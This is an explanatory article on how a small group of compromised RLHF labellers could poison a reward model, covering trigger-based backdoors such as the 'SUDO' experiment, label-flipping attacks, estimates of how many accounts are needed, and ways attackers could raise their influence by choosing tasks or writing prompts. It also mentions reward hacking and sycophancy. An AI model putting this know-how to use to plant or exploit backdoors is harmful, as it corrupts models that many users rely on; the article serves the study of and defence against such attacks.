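# How a small coordinated group of compromised human labellers can poison the reward model in RLHF

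## How do human choices become the reward that trains a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities, such as tact or helpfulness, that people recognise easily but nobody can write down as a rule. They pay or ask people, called labellers, to choose the better of two answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a numerical score, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the approach in 2017, and ChatGPT made it widely known in 2022.

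Labellers' choices set the target of training, so a labeller who serves an attacker might be able to move that target. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described this weakness early. How serious it is depends on how a single choice affects each stage of training.

### From a raw model to preference pairs

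A language model that has only been trained on web text continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026), gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts paired with good answers and train it to predict each answer piece by piece, until it replies to the question with "Paris". They usually keep a frozen copy of the resulting model, called the reference policy. The version that continues learning is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

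The next step is to collect preferences. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together form a preference pair. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used little data by later standards. Lambert puts the totals at about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with comparisons for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

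*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists several decisions that developers make about labelling: whom to recruit, how to word the instructions, how to check the work, and how to combine the opinions of labellers who disagree. A developer can check labellers against "gold" answers written in-house, or against one another. Where several people judge the same pair, the developer can take the majority's choice or record the percentage who chose each answer. Comparing labellers and combining their choices both require more than one opinion per pair, which developers do not always collect. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) points out that in the large public dataset Anthropic released in 2022, a single person wrote each prompt and also ranked the two answers.

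### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is typically the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Labellers never supply numbers, though, only choices, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for contests between pairs. It makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

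P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training then looks for rewards under which the labellers' actual choices would have been likely. For each pair it computes a loss,

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

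and adjusts the reward model's parameters to bring the total down.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5, which means it predicts that A will win with probability 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller chooses A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller chooses B. The label pushes on the gap between the two rewards with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the rejected answer. A vote for A therefore widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, while a vote for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73, so a label that contradicts the current scores here pushes them almost three times as hard as one that confirms them. The formula doesn't include who made the choice or why, so a given choice has the same effect whether it comes from an honest mistake, an unusual taste or a deliberate lie.

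The model's predictions depend only on the differences between answers' scores, so adding ten points to every score would change none of them. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's account of how it trained an open model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one public reward model over several datasets. On Anthropic's pairs, the chosen answers averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41, while on pairs from a chatbot-comparison website the averages were 17.06 and 12.08. The scores have no common zero across datasets, so the negative averages do not mean that the Anthropic answers were bad.

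Reward models also often disagree with their labellers. Rando and Tramèr trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the Anthropic data before any tampering, and it gave the higher reward to the answer that people had preferred in 73% of test pairs, on a par with the best results on the dataset. A developer using similar data should expect the model to disagree with labellers on roughly one pair in four, even without an attack.

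### Optimising the policy

In the last stage the policy writes new answers to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. No labeller sees these answers, honest or otherwise. The aim of training is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy. E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they drift apart. The number β sets the price of drifting. With β at 0.1, if the policy has become twenty times as likely as the reference policy to give a certain answer, the penalty takes 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, off that answer's reward.

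The KL penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones labellers compared. Without it, training tends to find odd answers that score highly but that nobody would like, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to increase its reward.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in the early RLHF papers. The policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and a helper network estimates the score to expect. PPO then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers that scored better than expected and lowers it for those in answers that scored worse. The word "proximal" refers to a restraint on these changes: once an update has moved a token's probability by more than a set proportion,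 often 20%, PPO gives no incentive to move it further in that direction until the policy has written a new batch. Many newer recipes, including Rufus-Air, use a related algorithm called GRPO, which drops the helper network and compares each answer's score with the average score of other answers to the same prompt.

Best-of-N training uses the reward model as a filter. The policy writes N answers to each prompt, the developer keeps the one with the highest score, and the policy then trains on the winners just as it did in supervised fine-tuning. Lambert treats this kind of filtering, under the name rejection sampling, as the most basic RLHF technique. The pressure comes from N: at N = 1 the reward model has no influence, and it gains influence as N grows. But the filter can only select what the policy already writes now and then. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing turns up in about 15%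 of batches of sixteen. (Developers can also pick the best of N answers when a user asks a question, without any further training.)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution that links every reward function to one best policy. DPO inverts this link and treats β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) as the reward that a policy implies. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the language model itself. Training on that loss raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference policy, and the developer doesn't have to sample or score new answers. However, learning stays tied to a fixed set of answers, which is why Chang and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning for Rufus-Air. Because DPO has no separate reward model, a corrupted pair also acts on the language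 model directly.

### How much still rests on human labels

In 2022, human comparisons were central to the process. Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of a longer sequence, and three cheaper signals have replaced much of the human comparison. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, a fixed rule replaces the learned reward model. For instance, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparison instead of a human labeller. With rubrics, which suit prompts without a single right answer, a judge model marks each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt. Much of the change is due to price. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one AI judgement costs less than a cent.

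The Allen Institute for AI released the complete data behind its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can see how far it replaced human comparisons. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained with DPO on pairs of answers that no person had compared. For the reasoning model, they had a large model and a very small one each answer 200,000 prompts, and marked the large model's answers as chosen. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the chat model's data down into 125,000 pairs of that kind, 125,000 that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had judged, and 10,000 longer conversations. In the reinforcement learning that followed, about four fifths of the reasoning model's roughly 105,000 prompts had answers or constraints that a program could check, and a judge model scored the answers to the rest. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL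 penalty and saw no over-optimisation. Real users had still written many of the prompts, and the team tried out candidate models by hand before choosing one.

Preference data can matter a great deal even when later training uses mostly checked rewards. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with users whether or not they are right) more than doubled after the DPO stage, and the later training did not undo the increase. This evidence covers only one habit in one small model, and nobody trained the habit in deliberately.

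Other developers still train on human choices, often ones that somebody else collected. NVIDIA trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on HelpSteer3, a dataset of about 38,000 comparisons, along with public votes from a chatbot-comparison site and some synthetic safety data. The RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same mixture. According to Lambert, the HelpSteer line of work combines human preferences from the contractor Scale AI with feedback from language models.

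Rufus-Air is further removed from human labellers, because Chang and colleagues at Amazon commissioned no labels. They put RLHF last of eight training stages because a learned reward is the easiest kind to game. For that stage, they took 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's dataset, ignored the human choices attached to them, and scored the policy's answers with a publicly available reward model, so they inherited whatever labels had shaped it. The stage raised Rufus-Air's win rate on a creative-writing test from 39% to 53%, which shows that a preference reward can still improve a model where no program can check the answer.

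The companies with the strongest models do not publish their training recipes in this detail, so outsiders cannot work out what percentage of the feedback comes from humans. Lambert is confident that AI feedback has not fully replaced people, and reports that much of the industry regards human data as a substantial competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while synthetic labels are low in noise but biased. Human comparisons now probably supply a small part of the training signal by volume, mostly for open-ended qualities that are hard to check in any other way. Some of those comparisons shape several models at once, which if anything makes them a more attractive target.

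### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data to change what the model does. The crudest version makes the model worse, which developers tend to notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because it is a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a word, phrase or feature of the prompt or answer that the attacker has tied to the behaviour. Rando and Tramèr describe a backdoored reward model as one that should rank answers as honest labellers would when the trigger is absent and reverse that ranking when it is present. The reversal achieves the attacker's aim, and the normal ranking the rest of the time lets the reward model pass ordinary tests.

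Casper and colleagues had described how a labeller might do this. RLHF at scale needs many labellers, and some projects let them talk with the model about anything they like. A malicious labeller could introduce a trigger phrase into conversations and choose the harmful answer whenever the phrase appears. They called the problem "tractable", meaning that better methods could address it without abandoning RLHF. Their evidence was indirect, since it came from other researchers who had planted behaviours through supervised fine-tuning with very few examples and had shown that poisoning web-scale datasets was realistic. They wrote that it was unclear whether the same would work through preference labels. A labeller in RLHF has less control than someone who writes fine-tuning examples, because the model writes the answers and the labeller only chooses between them.

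## Who could the compromised labellers be, and what can they change?

To exploit this weakness, an attacker has to control some of the labels. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to do this. The attacker can bribe people who already work on a project, or join it through a crowdsourcing site or an outsourcing firm. They could also create fake accounts, or infect an honest worker's device with malware that submits comparisons in the worker's name. Depending on the method, money, accounts or infected devices limit how many labels the attacker can change, and Wu and colleagues express this maximum as a budget.

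The "group" of compromised labellers may be a single person with several accounts. A reward model learns the same thing from one person with ten accounts as from ten bribed people, but the attacker doesn't have to persuade ten people to keep a secret that any of them could report. A developer who checks labellers against one another would also mistake the ten accounts for ten independent opinions.

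### What is known about the workforce

Labelling projects can be very large. Some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in Cox's 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Pay varies widely. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour to lawyers who will train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers, the median wage was $15 an hour and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. The survey covers data work in general, not only preference labelling.

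Low pay makes bribery plausible, but it doesn't show how many labellers would accept a bribe. Lambert estimates that each comparison costs roughly $1 to $10, so a developer pays about $200 to $2,100 for 212 honest labels, the number that Rando and Tramèr corrupted in their smallest attack. The price of dishonest labels is unknown, but the total could be tiny compared with the cost of training a model.

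There is better evidence that people trade labelling accounts. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as buyers and sellers in online groups that trade accounts on labelling platforms, most often Scale AI's Outlier. Outlier pays people in Europe and North America far more than people in Kenya or India, so workers in poorer countries use accounts in richer ones and split the earnings with the owner. One Kenyan worker said that the owner of a Canadian account gave him half. Another man said that he ran a team of such workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These are the traders' own claims, and one seller took $100 from the reporters without handing over an account. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, according to an extract in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, and Meta removed about 40 groups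 and pieces of content in response.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. But a check made when an account opens is weak evidence of who uses it a month later. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that a privacy group filed five complaints in Europe in October 2026 about Outlier's tracking and biometric checks. Scale AI rejected the allegations.

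The best-documented planted workers are in IT. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a warning from 13 October, describes thousands of state-controlled workers who take remote jobs at Western companies. They use stolen identities, rent established professional profiles and pay Americans to appear on camera for them. Some pass the work on to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, so an employer may be three steps removed from the person doing the work. The workers seek salaries, data to steal and opportunities for extortion, and the FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85–90% of the revenue. The warning does not mention labellers, but it does establish that a state can place large numbers of people in remote jobs, and labelling is often remote work.

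### Fraud and sabotage

Nearly all of this misconduct is fraud for pay. People who rent accounts want the platform to accept their work, so they have a reason to label roughly as instructed. So do the contractors Cox reports on, whose employers dismissed them for using AI to label. One contractor said this was "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly. Another, who had lost the job this way, said they had needed "a little boost".

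Careless labels harm a reward model differently from hostile ones. If 80% of honest labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and a tenth of all labels are random clicks, the share for A falls to 77%. Random clicks pull every preference towards 50% but never past it, and they favour no trigger. AI-written labels are less random, since many workers may consult the same chatbot and copy the same errors, but nobody chose those errors for a purpose. A poisoner's labels all push the reward model in the same direction whenever the trigger is present.

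An anonymous contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they tried to sabotage training by choosing at random or picking the worst answer. They doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The contractor mentioned no accomplices or trigger, and the only evidence is their own account. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a group coordinating its labels to plant a backdoor. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful backdoor would stay hidden and companies have little reason to publicise an attempt they caught.

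### Four powers

The damage a compromised labeller can do depends on which of four things the project allows them to do: choose between answers, write prompts, write or edit answers, and decide which tasks to take.

Wu and colleagues study an attacker who can only flip labels, not change the answers. The attacker wants to promote or demote certain outcomes, such as a product or a type of harmful answer, without using a trigger. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily have about this much power. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that they review prompts written by real ChatGPT users, then rate and criticise the answers.

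Even this modest power depends on how much of the dataset the attacker can see and change. Wu and colleagues study one setting in which the attacker sees the whole dataset and picks the most useful labels to flip, and another in which the attacker knows and can change only part of it. Ordinary labellers are closer to the second setting, because they see only the pairs they are given to label, while an intruder in the company's database would be closer to the first. A success rate from the first setting therefore overstates what a few contractors could achieve by flipping the same number of labels.

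A labeller who also writes prompts can decide when the trigger appears. Rando and Tramèr assume an attacker with this power, who adds the trigger to harmful requests and otherwise follows the plan that Casper and colleagues had described. They also assume that the developer reuses the same prompts for reinforcement learning, which brings the trigger into that stage too. No human labeller took part in their experiment. They added the trigger to existing prompts in Anthropic's data and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. The model had written those answers without seeing the trigger, and in a live project it might have reacted to the unusual word.

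Labellers have even more control when they can change the answers. In the last phase of Anthropic's data collection, some workers could edit one of the model's two answers, and the company stored the edited version as better than the original. These edits made up less than 10% of that phase's data, or fewer than about 2,200 comparisons, according to Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In some newer jobs, workers write the answers themselves. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a project run by the recruiter Mercor on which hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed checklists for judging answers. A person with that job can put the trigger and the behaviour in the same example without waiting for a model to produce them. A corrupted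 checklist could also affect every answer that a judge model later scores with it.

A small group of compromised labellers can have much more influence if its members can choose their tasks. The trigger share, s, is the share of comparisons involving the trigger that compromised labellers decide. Suppose a group labels 2% of a set of 42,500 pairs, which is 850 pairs, and 1,000 pairs in the set involve the trigger. If the developer assigns tasks at random, the group will decide about 20 of those 1,000, so s is about 2%. If the group can look through the queue and choose its tasks, it could decide as many as 850 of them with the same amount of work, raising s to 85%.

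### One person for both jobs

Bai and colleagues had each crowdworker hold a whole conversation with the model. At every turn the worker chose between two answers, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the harmlessness half of the project, workers were asked to provoke bad behaviour and choose the more harmful answer. Training then treated the other answer as preferred, so a dishonest labeller would have chosen the less harmful one.

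Bai and colleagues chose this arrangement because they guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers well, and because they found writing easier to spot-check than choices. The usual checks worked poorly for open-ended conversations. For instance, workers who raised difficult subjects faced harder choices, so they tended to get lower agreement scores from reviewers. Bai and colleagues therefore did not filter workers by agreement. When they later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', the two matched only about 63% of the time, so an odd choice would not have stood out much.

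Rando and Tramèr suggest that one person could choose the prompt and another rank the answers, which would make poisoning harder. Suppose compromised labellers do 1% of each job and put the trigger in every prompt they write, which gives 425 triggered prompts in a set of 42,500. If they rank the answers to their own prompts, they decide all 425 comparisons. If the developer instead sends each prompt to a random ranker, compromised labellers will decide only about four, or 1%. Honest labellers will rank the other 421, and their choices will train the reward model to ignore the trigger.

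### A trigger in the prompt or in the answer

Anyone who knows the trigger can later type it in a prompt to set off the behaviour. Because the trigger is in the prompt, both answers in a preference pair respond to it, so the labeller needs them to differ in the behaviour the attacker wants. Rando and Tramèr assume that the answers come from a model without safety training, which will often comply with a harmful request. A model that already refuses such requests might give two refusals, leaving the labeller no harmful answer to prefer.

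A trigger in the answer is a feature of the text, such as a brand name. The attacker wants the reward model to score answers with that feature more highly, so that the policy learns to produce it for everyone. A labeller who only chooses between answers can advance this attack mainly when exactly one of them mentions the brand, which depends on what the model happens to write. If neither answer mentions it, the choice gives the reward model no information about the brand. If both do, the brand contributes about equally to the two rewards and mostly cancels out, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only their difference.

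Pairs in which exactly one answer has the feature may be scarce. If the feature appears independently in a fraction q of answers, the share of such pairs is 2q(1 − q). For a feature in 1% of answers, that is just under 2%, or about 840 of 42,500 pairs. Labellers who do 1% of the work, on randomly assigned tasks, would see about eight of them. The real number would probably be lower, since two answers to the same question tend to mention the same things. If the same labellers had written the prompts, they could have created 425 triggered pairs.

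Labellers with the other powers can ease this shortage. Those who edit answers can insert the feature, and those who pick tasks can look for pairs that contain it. Those who write prompts can make the feature more likely to appear. For example, a question about cameras makes the answers more likely to mention camera brands. If the feature is already common, the compromised labellers don't need these powers, but honest labellers will also judge many of the pairs that contain it.

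### From people to a poisoning rate

Two poisoning rates help estimate how many people an attack would need. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, corrupting 0.5% of the pairs was enough to mislead the reward model, but getting the backdoor into the finished model took around 5%. Their dataset held about 42,500 pairs, so those rates come to 212 and about 2,100 pairs. At four comparisons per conversation, a labeller would produce 212 pairs in some 53 conversations.

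The number of labellers needed is

labellers = (poisoning rate × pairs in the set) / (pairs per labeller × share of them corrupted),

rounded up to a whole person. Bai and colleagues give some idea of how much one labeller produces. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of their data. If that also held for the 42,500 pairs, each of the 20 would have labelled about 1,700, or 4% of the set. It may not have held, because the 80% refers to the whole collection and a wider pool of workers did much of the harmlessness work. A demographic survey reached 143 workers altogether, and an even split among them would give each about 300 pairs. The table uses both figures and assumes that compromised labellers corrupt everything they touch.

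| Pairs in the set | Poisoning rate | Corrupted pairs | Labellers needed at 300 pairs each | Labellers needed at 1,700 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42,500 | 0.5% | 212 | 1 | 1 |
| 42,500 | 5% | 2,125 | 8 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 17 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 | 167 | 30 |

On a dataset like Anthropic's, one person could reach the lower rate under either assumption, and the higher rate would take two to eight people. If the attack could use only a tenth of each labeller's pairs, the lower rate would take eight people labelling 300 pairs each, or two labelling 1,700 each.

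A million pairs would make the attack harder to organise. Corrupting 5% of them would take at least 30 very productive people or accounts, or 167 less productive ones, which is no longer a small group. The attackers would still need to do the same share of the labelling, but more of them would have to cooperate. This would hinder an attacker who has to bribe individuals more than one who controls many accounts. Merging smaller sets into a large one also dilutes an attack confined to one of them. The 2,125 corrupted pairs that make up 5% of the smaller set are only 0.2% of a million. All of this assumes that an attack needs a certain percentage of the data. If a fixed number of pairs were enough, a larger set would offer no protection.

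The table also applies only when one labeller judges each pair. If three randomly assigned labellers judge each pair and the majority decides, the group controls a pair only when at least two of the three are compromised. If the group makes up a fraction x of the workforce, that happens with probability 3x² − 2x³. The group would have to be about 4% of the workforce to control 0.5% of the pairs, and more than 13% to control 5%. The developer pays for three labels per pair instead of one, and the calculation fails if the attacker can choose tasks or steer several accounts to the same pair.

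## Why can a few consistent labels corrupt a reward model, and how few are enough?

The poisoning rates in that table come from a single set of experiments. A short calculation with the Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why such low rates can be enough, and when they are probably too low.

### A reward bonus for the trigger

The simplest case is a trigger in the answer, such as a brand name. Consider only the pairs in which exactly one answer mentions the brand, and suppose the two answers are otherwise equally good. Honest labellers don't care about the brand, so they choose the answer that mentions it half the time. Compromised labellers choose it every time. If they decide a share s of these comparisons, the trigger wins

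s × 1 + (1 − s) × ½ = (1 + s) / 2

of them. The reward model can fit this pattern only by adding a bonus, b, to every answer that contains the trigger. Since the answers are otherwise equal, b is the whole gap between their rewards, and the predicted chance that the trigger wins is σ(b). Each vote for the trigger raises b with a strength of 1 − σ(b), and each vote against it lowers b with a strength of σ(b). Training settles where the two pushes balance:

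(1 + s)/2 × (1 − σ(b)) = (1 − s)/2 × σ(b)

This happens when σ(b) = (1 + s)/2, so the bonus is

b = ln((1 + s) / (1 − s)).

With a trigger share of 5%, the bonus is a barely noticeable 0.10. At 50% it is 1.10, enough to cancel a difference in quality that would make honest labellers prefer the other answer 75% of the time. At 95% it is 3.66, enough for an answer with the trigger to tie with one that honest labellers would prefer 97.5% of the time.

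The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, because pairs without the trigger carry no information about b. The overall poisoning rate matters only through its effect on s. Suppose a group corrupts 190 pairs in a set of 42,500, a poisoning rate of about 0.45%. The bonus then depends on how many comparisons involving the trigger the honest labellers decide:

| Comparisons decided by the group | Comparisons decided by honest labellers | Trigger share, s | How often the trigger wins | Reward bonus |
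|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 10 | 95% | 97.5% | 3.66 |
| 190 | 190 | 50% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 190 | 3,610 | 5% | 52.5% | 0.10 |

The group gives the same number of labels in every row. If the trigger is rare, few honest labels count against it, but on a common feature honest labellers will outvote the group. Letting labellers choose their tasks is risky for the same reason. In the earlier example, it raised a group's trigger share from 2% to as much as 85%, which would raise the bonus from 0.04 to 2.51 with no extra labels.

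In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model, such as who made each choice. They prove that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. An indifferent labeller counts as half a vote for each side, as in the calculation above. Because training works like an election, labellers can gain influence by misreporting their preferences. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

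### Why random mistakes do less harm

Independent mistakes mostly cancel out. If 190 people choose between the brand and its rival by tossing a coin, the vote counts will typically differ by about 14, the square root of 190, and either side may come out ahead. If all 190 agree to choose the brand, the difference is 190. With 19,000 votes, the differences are about 138 and 19,000, so the advantage of coordination grows with the number of votes.

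Random swaps, like the random clicks in the previous section, weaken a real preference but reverse it only if they affect more than half the labels. If a software fault swaps 30% of labels at random, an answer that 80% of honest labellers prefer still wins 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and the gap between the two answers' fitted rewards shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49.

Experiments with random errors agree. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models performed about as well as before until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on a standard test of reward models was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random and 75.7% when half were. (Those percentages make the noise sound worse than it is, because many random labels are right by luck.)

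Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured both the ranking and the gap using Anthropic's data. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank faster, halving when about 16% of labels were swapped in a model with 86 million parameters and about 33% in one with 2 billion. A developer who checks only accuracy would miss much of this damage.

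Reward models are less robust when the errors are concentrated. When Wenbin Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that accuracy fell sharply as errors whose probability depends on the example became more common. So the finding that reward models tolerate 30% noise does not show that they can withstand a much smaller number of wrong labels that all concern the same trigger.

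### What the calculation leaves out

Honest labellers often do care about the behaviour that the attacker wants. If the trigger is in the prompt and the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests, most honest labellers will choose the harmless answer. Let h be the share of honest labellers who do so. The harmful answer then wins

s + (1 − s)(1 − h)

of the triggered comparisons, which is more than half only if s is greater than 1 − 1/(2h). The group needs a third of these comparisons when 75% of honest labellers oppose it, 44% when 90% do, and half when they all do. For a phrase that honest people often type, this is a demanding condition for a small group. For a phrase that only the group types, it is no obstacle, because the group decides every comparison.

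In that last case, where s reaches 100%, the formula gives an infinite bonus because there are no votes against the trigger to limit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the loss may then have no minimum, and they add a small penalty on large rewards to fix this. In practice, training also stops after a limited number of passes through the data. With either limit, the bonus again depends on the number of corrupted labels. For example, if the penalty is b²/2, ten unanimous labels produce a bonus of 1.6, a hundred produce 3.4, and a thousand produce 5.2. The first labels add the most because each label has less effect as the model learns to predict it.

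The calculation also assumes that the reward model can easily find the trigger. A real network has to learn which part of the text predicts the odd choices. It may need many examples, or it may also give the bonus to text that merely resembles the trigger. Only experiments can show how easily it learns the right pattern.

### Reversing a reward model with 212 pairs

Rando and Tramèr tested the case in which the attacker controls every comparison that contains the trigger. Their trigger was the word "SUDO", placed at the end of prompts from the harmlessness half of Anthropic's dataset. They trained reward models from the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. For simplicity, they also left the poisoned examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, but they report that the attack works when those examples are left out.

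They scored each reward model on about 2,200 test pairs, first as written and then with the trigger added to every prompt. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered pairs in which the honestly preferred answer gets the higher reward, and triggered accuracy is the same share once the trigger is present. (Their text once gives the smallest poisoning rate as 0.05%, but this is a misprint. The 212 pairs are 0.5% of the set, and their results tables use that figure.)

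| Poisoning rate | 7B, clean accuracy | 7B, triggered accuracy | 13B, clean accuracy | 13B, triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

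A triggered accuracy of 50% would be no better than chance, and anything lower means that the reward model tends to prefer the answer honest labellers rejected. The lowest figure to expect is about 27%, because a model that ranks 73% of pairs correctly without the trigger will rank 27% correctly if the trigger reverses all its rankings. On the rough assumption that the trigger reverses right and wrong rankings equally often, 212 corrupted pairs reversed about two thirds of the 7B model's rankings, and a poisoning rate of 5% reversed nearly all of them.

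The pattern fits the calculation with unanimous labels. The trigger share was the same at every poisoning rate, so only the number of corrupted pairs changed, and the first 212 produced most of the effect. As the poisoning rate rose, the pairs with the largest reward gaps in favour of the harmless answer without the trigger became the pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the harmful answer with it.

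Accuracy on clean data hardly changed even when a tenth of the data was poisoned, so a developer who ran the usual test would have seen nothing wrong with the reward model.

The larger model was no safer. It was harder to reverse than the smaller one at 0.5% and easier at 3%, and by 5% there was almost no difference. The small differences mean little, because with 2,200 test pairs chance can move a result by about a percentage point, and Rando and Tramèr report only one figure for each setting. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and Rando and Tramèr caution that larger ones still need testing.

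They also trained 7B reward models with six other triggers, ranging from a single character to a phrase describing the attacker's purpose, and found similar trends for all of them. This may be because honest workers would rarely or never type these strings, so the attacker decided nearly all the comparisons that contained them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an everyday word would work as well.

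Most of the experiments poisoned pairs at random, but two tested whether choosing them carefully would help. One poisoned the conversations in which a clean reward model saw the largest difference between the harmless and harmful answers. The other poisoned only conversations about murder. At 0.5%, both attacks were weaker than random selection, with triggered accuracies of 49.1% and 54.4% compared with 42.5%. At 3% they were stronger, at 29.0% and 30.2% compared with 38.2%, and by 5% all three were about equal. Rando and Tramèr conclude that selection made little difference overall. The test prompts covered many kinds of harm, so the reward model poisoned only on murder had learnt to reverse its judgement on topics where it had never seen a poisoned example.

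These results apply only to the reward model. The backdoor needed a poisoning rate of around 5% to reach the finished model.

### Flipping labels without adding anything

Wu and colleagues tested their label-flipping attack on language-model data by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 30,000 pairs of answers labelled for harmlessness. They tried to make the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest rank above the others. In a separate attack, they tried to demote the answer it scored highest.

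Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, was enough for the attack to succeed completely in both directions, and it barely reduced overall accuracy. When Wu and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model with 1% of its labels poisoned, the language model chose a target answer 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack.

The dataset made this unusually easy because it contains many near-identical answers to a limited set of prompts. The attacker could find the comparisons involving answers like the target and flip their labels. A few dozen labels made up much of the evidence about that kind of answer, so the attacker in effect had a high trigger share without using a trigger. The result also comes from a single run, because training was expensive.

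Other kinds of data gave very different results, this time averaged over five runs:

- In promotion attacks on three simulated robots, a 10% poisoning rate gave about 90% success on one robot and just over 50% on the other two.
- On Atari games, the best promotion attack reached nearly 50% with 5% of the labels flipped.
- On comparisons built from Amazon product ratings, 1% was enough for 60–70% success and 5% for complete success. A simpler, linear reward model held out longer, and the attacker needed 10% for complete success.

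The attacker in these tests could usually see the whole dataset. In the robot and Atari tests, success declined fairly slowly when the attacker knew only part of the data. But a small group of labellers has a harder task, because it sees only the comparisons it is assigned. If the attack depends on 90 particular comparisons out of 30,000, a group that labels a random 5% of the set would expect to see only four or five of those 90.

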